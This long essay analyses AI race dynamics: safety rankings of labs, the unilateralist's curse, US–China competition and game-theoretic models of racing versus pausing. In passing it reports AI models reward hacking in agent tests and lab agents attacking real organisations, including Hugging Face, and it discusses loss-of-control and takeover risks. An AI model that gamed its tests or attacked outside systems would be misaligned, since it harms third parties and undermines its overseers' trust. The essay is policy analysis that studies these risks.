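A lab that searches its records thoroughly will find more of these incidents, and one that reports none may not have looked, so counting them is a poor way to rank the labs. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking and for publishing what it found. But it has the strongest reputation for safety of any lab, and it took about three months to discover that a mistake in setting up tests had led its models to attack real organisations. A lab that makes such mistakes with today's models can't assume that its own risk will be close to zero with much more capable ones.

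Premise 2 depends on the gap between *S* and *R*, so the incidents don't refute it by themselves. If they show that both are five points higher than people thought, the gap is unchanged, and a lab in the earlier example can still add up to 4.3 points of risk before it does more harm than good. The gap shrinks if the incidents show that the careful labs are less exceptional than people thought, and a lab can then add less risk before reaching that point.

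### Why every lab can think it is the safest

People tend to judge themselves generously. In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson reported that 88% of a group of American students considered themselves safer drivers than the group's median member. They may have been sincere, because people can define safe driving differently. A cautious driver may think safety is mostly about keeping to the speed limit, while a fast one thinks it is mostly about reflexes, and each can be the safest by their own standard.

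Labs have the same freedom to choose a standard. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how AI models behaved as autonomous agents in tests by the safety company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was best at avoiding reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. It exploited loopholes 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were best at resisting prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic came first in the *AI Safety Index*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can therefore each truthfully name a measure on which they lead.

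Self-interest also affects how people read evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident and had one bargain as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. 28% of the pairs failed to settle when they learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. The founders of AI labs chose their side long before most of the evidence on their labs' safety was available, and many have since become very rich.

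In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem that affects even unbiased people. They imagined scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Most think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, after which everybody knows. The unilateralist's curse is that when any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about acting, so the group acts more often than it should.

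Suppose founding a new frontier lab would make the world worse, and five well-meaning groups are considering it. Each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that its lab would help. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With twenty groups, it is about 99%. If the five groups instead took a majority vote, the chance of a wrong decision would be only about 6%.

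Bostrom and his co-authors proposed that people in this position should give weight to the judgment of others who could act but don't. A founder following this advice would ask how many equally informed people considered starting a safer lab and decided against it. The public mostly hears from the founders who went ahead, and those founders are likely to be the ones who overestimated how much good they would do.

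The curse doesn't show that any particular lab was a mistake. If a new lab would help, it is good that only one group has to recognize this for the lab to be founded. The founders of AI labs have read much the same books and talked to many of the same people, so their errors are probably not independent, and a vote among them would protect the world less well than the 6% suggests. The curse matters most when one group can start a race that nobody else would have started, and less when a lab joins a race already under way, because less depends on that lab's decision alone.

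### Checking from outside

Defenders of the labs reply that outsiders can check how safe the labs are compared with each other, which is a good answer to much of this. If outsiders can do that, nobody has to trust a founder's own opinion that he is the safer builder.

The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest comparison. Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. On a four-point scale, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Fortune (2025) reported that the same three labs ranked highest in the previous edition. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment.

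These grades are good evidence that Anthropic is more careful than xAI, but much weaker evidence that it is more careful than the labs that would probably gain most if it left, since OpenAI is less than half a grade point behind. They are also about to go out of date, because the experts considered nothing after June 3, 2026, and so didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face. The grades partly reward transparency and governance, so they don't translate into a probability of catastrophe. On existential safety, the area closest to the argument here, no company scored above a C−, so even the safest lab could still be very dangerous.

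METR's reviews examine a single company in more depth. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR then updated its review to account for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and had no remaining complaints about how the company presented its evidence.

The next report had a more serious problem. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section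 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The defenders are right, then, that outsiders can catch a careful lab being too generous to itself. But METR could do so only because Anthropic let it in, and the public can't examine most of the evidence METR relied on. This is awkward for a lab that asks people to believe it is safer, because publishing everything may speed up its rivals, while holding some back means outsiders have to take more on trust. Outside checks have also concentrated on how each lab behaves, with much less on how far each lab speeds up the others. A careful lab has to know that before it can claim that the world is safer for its taking part.

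## The same argument made for a country

Some labs justify building powerful AI by saying they are safer than other companies. Governments make the same argument about countries, saying that democracies must build it before autocracies do, and above all that the United States must build it before China.

### Why it might matter who wins

Dictatorships have always depended on people, so they can fall when dictators grow old, soldiers refuse to shoot, or officials change sides. A government with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might be able to watch everyone and replace its soldiers and officials with machines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, feared in 2024 that totalitarian rule could then last indefinitely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) rejects the race he recommended but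 calls this fear reasonable.

A permanent dictatorship could be a catastrophe comparable to losing control of AI. Either way, nearly everybody would lose any say over the future, and there might be no second chance. Someone who believes this can accept a somewhat higher risk of losing control in exchange for a lower risk of permanent tyranny. Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would help with safety, because a country that was well ahead could use some of that lead for extra alignment work.

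Many powerful people hold some version of this view. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first.

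People who want their country to lead in AI don't all want it for the same reason. Part of Aschenbrenner's case is that a country could use some of its lead to work on safety. A government that never intends to do so can't use that argument, and Rendall and his co-authors think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

### What a company can borrow

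A company can reasonably use the national argument, because a country's lead in AI consists largely of what its companies can do. But patriotism alone doesn't justify putting people in other countries at risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even if a race serves a country's interests, it doesn't follow that the country morally ought to race. The country's victory would also have to be much better for the world.

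The argument is much weaker for a company whose nearest rivals are in its own country. Suppose one American lab is two months ahead of a second, which is four and a half months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If the leader stopped, the American lead would shrink from six and a half months to four and a half, and if only the second lab stopped, the lead wouldn't change at all. Much of what either lab gains by hurrying is an advantage over the other, which doesn't help democracy. If Chinese labs learn from American releases, hurrying may even help China.

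A company can cite competition with China as a reason to oppose a law that would slow every American lab, but not as a reason why it has to beat another American lab.

### Would racing serve the country?

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to get AGI before anyone else, so a country can develop AI without racing. They trace the case for racing to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who gets that power, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. They first accept all four and argue that racing is still much more dangerous than its advocates suppose.

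Their list of dangers includes AI that pursues its own goals, people who use obedient AI to seize power, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a collapse caused by successive disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to machines because nobody can compete without them. Solving alignment would remove only the first of these. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and working institutions, which take more time than a race allows.

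Racing also weakens safety research. A test showing that a model is dangerous is of little use to a government that won't stop the model's release. Researchers have less time to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Advocates of racing reply that better AI could do much of the safety research. That could make up for the lost time, but only if racing countries used enough of that AI labor for safety despite the pressure to use it to get ahead.

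Next, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning would bring domination. A country with the thirtieth generation of AI might dominate one with the fifteenth, but perhaps not one with the twenty-ninth. Keeping a large lead would be hard, because AI companies can't yet prevent a determined state from stealing their models, and a desperate rival might sabotage or bomb their data centers. Recursive self-improvement could open a large gap quickly, but they argue that it would also raise the chance that nobody stays in control.

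If the United States couldn't turn a short lead into world domination, China probably couldn't either, so coming second would be less frightening.

Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer two alternatives. They are confident about cooperation but undecided about deterrence. Countries could cooperate by agreeing on safety rules, sharing safety research, or jointly refraining from building AGI, with checks and penalties for cheating. For deterrence, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, with missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time until better algorithms let people build dangerous AI without the huge data centers that make easy targets. A strike on a data center could also start a nuclear war.

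They express the whole argument as payoffs to a country that can race or refrain. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for the country, but only the order of the numbers matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both refrain | Only we race | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the extra dangers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
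| After adding the alternatives | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The bottom row is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it can trust the other to do the same.

In the third row, a country that races does as well as one that refrains if its rival refrains, and better if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy there, but this is true only of strict dominance, and the country still has no reason to hold back. The case against racing therefore depends on the last row, where cooperation makes mutual restraint more valuable. They don't estimate how likely that cooperation is, and although they show that a country should want it and try to get it, they don't show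 that the country should refrain from racing if the attempt fails.

Even in the last row, racing is the better reply to a rival who is certain to race. The paper takes no position on that case because it considers such certainty unrealistic. It argues that a country that refrains gives its rival less reason to fear being dominated, which makes the rival less likely to race.

### If nobody stays in control

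Rendall and colleagues describe three ways an AI race could end badly for the United States. The country could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or everybody could lose control of the winning AI.

War could come from miscalculation, because governments can't measure each other's AI as easily as they can count missiles, and both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. The paper acknowledges that a preventive attack on a nuclear power is hard to imagine, especially while officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the paper suggests a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

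If people lose control of the winning AI, it hardly matters which country built it. An American system that nobody can control doesn't protect Americans from dictatorship in any way they would care about. But who wins still matters if people keep control, so whether to race depends partly on how bad a lasting dictatorship would be compared with human extinction.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a free future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a lasting dictatorship is somewhere in between. If the United States races, there is a 40% chance that everyone loses control and dies. Otherwise, the United States wins 70% of the time and secures a free future, and China wins 30% of the time and imposes a dictatorship. If the United States stays out, China goes more slowly, with a 20% chance of losing control, and imposes a dictatorship if it succeeds. The two choices are equally good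 if the dictatorship is worth about 68. By these numbers, racing is better for anyone who values it lower, and clearly better for anyone who considers it nearly as bad as extinction. But if the chance of losing control in a race is 70% instead of 40%, the break-even value drops to about 30.

Aschenbrenner's case is therefore strongest for people who think life under a permanent dictatorship would be barely worth having. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than domination by a rival, which would make their case stronger than their payoffs imply. Rendall and his co-authors warn that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home, so an American victory might be worth less than 100. The example also leaves out a joint slowdown, which could be better than either choice.

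Even rivals don't want each other to lose control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries have the same reason to share solutions to alignment, even without a treaty.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, has used that range to argue that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar estimate.

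ChinaTalk puts China about six or seven months behind the United States, based mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which compares when companies release their models to the public. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks this method understates the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out.

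The analyst then asks how far behind China would be if it couldn't follow American labs so closely. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. Past gains from computing power suggest this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Without distillation, China would be 13 or 14 months behind.

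The analyst compares Chinese labs to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distillation, the labs can buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old, copy methods that American labs have already shown to work, or steal secrets. These other methods would make China's dependence greater than IFP's figure suggests.

The evidence behind these numbers is thin, though, and other analysts use different ones. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one but estimates that this amounts to a lead of one to two years.

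### What an American slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the United States limits its own labs, for example by capping their computing power or restricting their use of AI to automate AI research. The analyst thinks the United States would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power, so giving some up shortens the lead by less than one might expect. On IFP's figures, a sixteenfold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so halving American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months. The loss could be larger once AI systems do most of the research, because more computing power would then mean more researchers.

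In the other scenario, the labs keep building but test new models for longer before releasing them. If Chinese labs gain six months by learning from American models, a six-month delay deprives them of about six months of new models to learn from. So the United States would probably keep its lead, and might even extend it. But delaying releases isn't pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the labs, where tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face would continue.

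Both scenarios look worse for the United States if Chinese labs depend on it less than ChinaTalk believes. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, says its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. If Chinese labs are only six months behind mostly because of their own work, the United States could lose its lead by slowing down for more than six months.

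Events in late 2026 offer a partial test. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards that made their models harder to distill, and on November 19 a new American rule restricted the overseas data centers that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the next flagship model from Z.ai, another Chinese lab, then fell behind schedule, partly because of those safeguards. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up nine months behind.

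This supports ChinaTalk's view, but some people expect China to keep up anyway. In June 2026 Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, by early 2027. Z.ai's boss, Tang Jie, answered that it "won't take that long", according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. American restrictions may also push Chinese labs toward domestic chips that Washington can't control. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether those chips can support long training runs. Parrack, who thinks the United States has room to slow down, takes seriously the possibility that China will pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate.

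Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk from AI, but he has also written that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without letting China pull ahead. Even the higher estimate of that lead, 13 or 14 months, covers only the shorter end of his range. If he is right on both points, the United States could start slowing down alone, but it would probably need China's agreement to take the full two years.

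It is also unclear how large a lead American officials would consider enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes putting this question to people in Washington. None had a clear answer, though several had told her that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with pacing. A government that never says what lead it needs can put off slowing down forever. Qian argues that people keep finding new reasons to fear China, such as its electricity supply, which is about twice America's. But electricity doesn't make up for missing chips, and a slowdown of a year or so wouldn't change that.

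### How it looks from China

Chinese complaints are mostly about American restrictions rather than the speed of American labs. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese participants complained most about export controls and blacklists, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Several argued that limits on computing power could make AI less safe. Chinese labs generally treated safety as compliance with rules rather than as research worth doing for its own sake. This partly supports the American fear of a careless Chinese winner, but it also suggests that Beijing could make its labs more careful by changing the rules.

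Chinese leader Xi Jinping renewed the country's commitment to open-source AI in his speech at the conference, according to a Trivium China podcast. Chinese leaders have also spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI, according to *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace alone. An analyst of American policy told the Chinese news site Guancha, in an interview posted by Fudan University, that three US administrations in a row had treated China as their most important competitor in AI.

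None of these people was responding directly to the call for pacing, but their complaints suggest how Beijing might take it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" to give them time to slow down, and supporters of his approach want tighter export controls for the same reason. Chinese officials could easily conclude that Americans want to slow down only after making sure China can't catch up. The controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but that suspicion may make it harder to reach the agreement a longer slowdown would need.

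### Talking a race into existence

Some critics think American talk of a race is helping to start one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, concluded that the story of a US race with China to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when governments fear falling behind. The companies may well believe what they say, but governments should treat their warnings with the same caution as warnings from an arms manufacturer.

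Both governments have behaved in ways that don't fit an all-out race. The United States approved sales to China of the H200, a fairly advanced Nvidia chip, and China in effect blocked the imports to help its own chipmakers, according to Mint. A country that thought its survival depended on reaching superintelligence first would be unlikely to make either decision. Astral Codex Ten describes China's plan as a "fast follow", in which China accepts a lag of a year or two in AI models and tries to win by putting them into factories, robots and weapons sooner.

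That is still competition, and Chinese labs would want to match American ones whatever politicians in Washington said. But competing to sell AI is much less dangerous than racing to be the first with superintelligence, and the two countries have been moving closer to such a race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited the free movement of talent and the number of freely downloadable models as signs that no race to AGI had begun. Since then, Washington has tightened its controls on computing power, and Trivium China's hosts have discussed possible Chinese restrictions on sending models abroad. An American president has also said that whoever wins AI wins, and if China's leaders come to believe him, they will have a strong reason to race.

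## Whether the incentives really form a race

People can race even when going fast isn't in their interest. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued for years that this may be true of AI. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they aren't in a chess tournament. She also imagines cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies get one. The fact that other cities want a horse doesn't show whether it contains treasure or enemy soldiers.

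Grace points out that people use the race to justify both moving fast at great risk to others and giving up on persuading other players to slow down. Both justifications require that going fast is each player's best move. If it isn't, people are being put at risk because of a mistake, and the rivals have a selfish reason to stop as soon as they understand their own interests.

A lab could reply that a rival who builds dangerous AI because it wrongly expects an advantage still builds it. That is true, and sometimes the best response to a racing rival is to race. But it is easier to persuade a rival to correct a mistake than to give up a real advantage, so a lab in this position has less excuse for not trying to persuade it.

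In a 2023 TIME article, Grace argued that AI development differs from an ordinary arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. She compared it to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than someone else in the crowd.

### An example with two labs

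Suppose two labs can each race or pause. If both pause, each gets 60. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 50. But whenever either lab races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case each lab gets −200 instead. These numbers are only illustrative.

A lab that races alone then has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × 200. The table gives one lab's expected payoffs at two levels of risk.

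| Chance of catastrophe | The lab's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pause | 60 | −20 |
| 10% | Race | 70 | 25 |
| 20% | Pause | 60 | −40 |
| 20% | Race | 40 | 0 |

At 10%, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each lab whatever its rival does, so both race and get 25 each, though they could have had 60 each by pausing. At 20%, they are in an assurance game, because each lab does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. The game changes at about 13%, where racing alone is worth exactly 60, the same as pausing together.

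The payoff for falling behind doesn't affect where the switch comes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, makes the same point with a similar model. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If doom is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. The post replies to Hunter Ash, an opponent of slowing down, who had claimed that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

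One commenter objected that winning could be as good as doom would be bad, especially for someone who expects AI to save him from aging. If winning alone is worth 200 in the example above, the switch moves from 13% to 35%. A lab head who badly wants to win could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma at a level of risk where most people would prefer that everybody pause. Grace similarly argued in TIME that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might.

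### What trust can do

In the assurance game, nobody has to punish cheating, because a lab that expects its rival to pause wants to pause too. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, though, pausing is the better choice only if the lab thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to pause. At a 30% risk, that threshold falls to about 41%.

The more a lab fears losing, the more confident it has to be that its rival will hold back. If falling behind is worth −100 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner would dominate the loser, a lab facing a 20% risk has to be about 86% confident. This is the best way to understand Aschenbrenner's argument, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because "breakout" is too easy. Ash adds that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but can't build its own superintelligence in retaliation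 once a rival has secretly built one and turned it on. These arguments show that a vague promise from a rival wouldn't be enough, though they don't prove that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

Rivals can also make losing less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to convince another state that it won't use that advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. It might arrange things so that breaking its word later would harm it, or take a loss in advance that only a state with good intentions would accept. If this raised the value of falling behind from −100 back to 0, the confidence needed for a pause would drop from 86% to 67%.

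At a 10% risk, trust isn't enough, because a lab that is certain its rival will pause still gains 10 by racing. The agreement therefore needs a penalty of more than 10, or more than 20 if cheats are caught only half the time. Both labs should welcome such a penalty, since each would then get 60 instead of 25. A lab that says it is trapped in a prisoner's dilemma therefore has a strong selfish reason to support enforcement, and lobbying against a law that bound its rivals equally would be strange.

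Rivals can sometimes enforce an agreement themselves by threatening to race if anyone cheats. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, studies when this works. In its basic model, two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain to one from speeding up while the other does not exceeds the expected harm from the extra danger, which both share. That gain is the increase in the country's chance of finishing first, multiplied by how much better it is to finish first than second.

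They then let the countries choose repeatedly until one develops AGI, which ends the game. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, a country that cheats faces retaliation for a long time, and restraint can last. If AGI could arrive in the next round, the cheating country may win before anyone retaliates. The threat of retaliation would therefore weaken just as recursive self-improvement made restraint more urgent.

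### When the rival is certain to race

Some people think the race has gone too far for any of this to matter. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance researcher Tan models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both equally. Tan shows that the size of the catastrophe then has no effect on when they deploy. A player who holds back while the other deploys suffers the same harm, so the harm cancels out when the player compares leading with following.

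The same thing happens in the right-hand column of the table, where the rival races. Racing is better than pausing by 45 points when the risk is 10% and by 40 points when it is 20%. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change either difference.

Tan calls the result a suicide region, in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose a player spends 10 to deploy, each player loses 200 in a catastrophe, and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. Fear of a rival will lead a player to deploy if the prize is worth more than 12.5. Without that fear, deployment is worth the risk only if the prize is worth more than 62.5. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the second threshold to 112.5 and doesn't change the first, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

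Tan also considers what he calls benevolent preemption, in which players race because they think their rivals are less safe. This is premise 2 of the race justification, and he cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples. If a player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, going first is worth an extra 20 points (10% of 200). That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore makes the player more eager to go first.

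If the player is right about its rival, and the rival is about to deploy, going first reduces the risk. But each player may think it is the safer one, which Tan connects to the unilateralist's curse.

The weak point in Tan's argument is his assumption that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the player waits. He concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. But if both players kept to a pause, neither would face a racing rival. Tan's model shows how bad things get once rivals are certain to race. Since he assumes that certainty, a lab can't use his model as evidence for it.

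Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. In the example, if the loser received at least 44% of the prize, players would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both. Full liability would require a developer to put up twice the cost of global ruin in advance. Tan admits this is impossible but thinks a smaller amount would still help.

He also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for this. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei called for pacing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company endorsed his essay within 48 hours. But as Aditya Sinha observed in The New Indian Express, none of them named a rate, so they gave up nothing by endorsing it.

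Racing isn't always the best response, even to a rival that will never stop. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if one lab races and 40% if both do. If the rival races, racing is now worth −50 and pausing −40. A lab that thinks a second racer would raise the risk this much should pause whatever its rival does.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes another case, in which the rival spends nothing on safety and unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. Grace assumes that a lab which puts all its effort into safety has no chance of winning, but that its safety work helps the rival half as much as it would have helped the lab itself. In her model, the lab should still put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and this result depends on a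 reckless rival using the research.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams choose how many precautions to take, and precautions slow them down. The team with the highest ability minus precautions builds AI first, and the more precautions it took, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Teams also vary in enmity, which is how much they hate losing to each other. At maximum enmity, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

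Surprisingly, they find that teams can become more dangerous as they learn more about each other. In one case, two teams have maximum enmity, and their abilities can differ by up to twice the advantage gained from dropping all precautions. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, the formulas give no risk of disaster. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own ability and 42% if each knows both.

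A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to think that cutting a corner will decide the race, while one that sees a rival just behind it has very good reason to think so. A team that discovers it is far ahead can relax, but in this model that happens too rarely to make up for the close races.

Halving the enmity reduces the risk from 42% to 23%. Adding competitors increases it, and with five teams the risk is 60% even when no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Teams that know everyone's ability are generally less safe than teams that know only their own, but they can be safer when enmity is low and ability matters little. Teams that know nothing about ability are never less safe than either.

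This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants labs to be open about their progress. METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up, for example, might frighten other labs into cutting corners. But rivals who can't observe each other will find it hard to trust an agreement, as Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledged. The teams in their model can't make agreements, so it leaves out the main benefit of openness.

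Rivals should be calmer when they have evidence that a competitor is keeping its promise, but evidence that it is a month from winning may alarm them. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm players while AGI is far away, but he thinks a player who learns that its rival has nearly finished may rush out an unsafe system.

### A leader and a laggard

The models so far mostly treat the rivals as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, lets one state be ahead of the other. Each state can race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe.

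Their model has four parameters. The first is the gap in capability between the states. The second is the winner's advantage, which is zero if the loser does just as well and one if the winner takes everything. The third is the harm from losing control, relative to the value of a safe win. The fourth is uncertainty about the technology.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. If the ratio is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it trusts the other to do so (Trust). Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Sinha notes that politicians who say nothing matters except winning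 AI are setting the winner's advantage at its maximum, where agreement is hardest.

The fourth region, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both are equally careful, and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then does best by pausing, even though its rival races. Its chance of winning falls to 62%, but its victory would be safe, and the overall risk of catastrophe drops from 15% to about 6%. The laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A leader in this position can't justify racing by claiming that its rival forces it to.

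Sinha calls Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* a "Subversion" document because it assumes that China won't stop and proposes export controls to hold China back. He argues that escaping Subversion requires the laggard to become more worried about catastrophe, and the model's results support this. The laggard would join a pause only if the harm from catastrophe were large enough, and that threshold rises from about 1.6 in an even race to 3.6 when the leader has an 88% chance of winning. A larger lead makes it safer for the leader to pause alone but makes a joint pause harder to reach.

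The model's assumptions favor pausing. A pause removes all the risk, and somebody still wins with a safe superintelligence, so it is closer to a race in which everyone takes full precautions than to a lasting ban. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. The model does refute the claim that racing must always be in a state's interest. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that whether a moratorium is in any state's interest today is "a separate question".

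### When rivals disagree about the risk

Suppose one of the two labs thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the other thinks it is 20%. The optimist races whatever happens. The pessimist would have paused if its rival had shared its view, but it can see that the optimist will race, so it races too. By its own estimate, it ends up with 0 when it could have had 60.

It can't fix this by promising to pause, because the optimist isn't afraid of being cheated. It can try to raise the optimist's estimate of the risk above 13%, or support an agreement with penalties, which the optimist should also want. If the optimist put the risk below about 3%, changing its mind would take even stronger evidence.

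Disagreements this large exist. According to the forum post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sinha reports that Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of Amodei's essay. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have been growing more worried, and cite the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks. That trend looks much less secure after Trump's remark.

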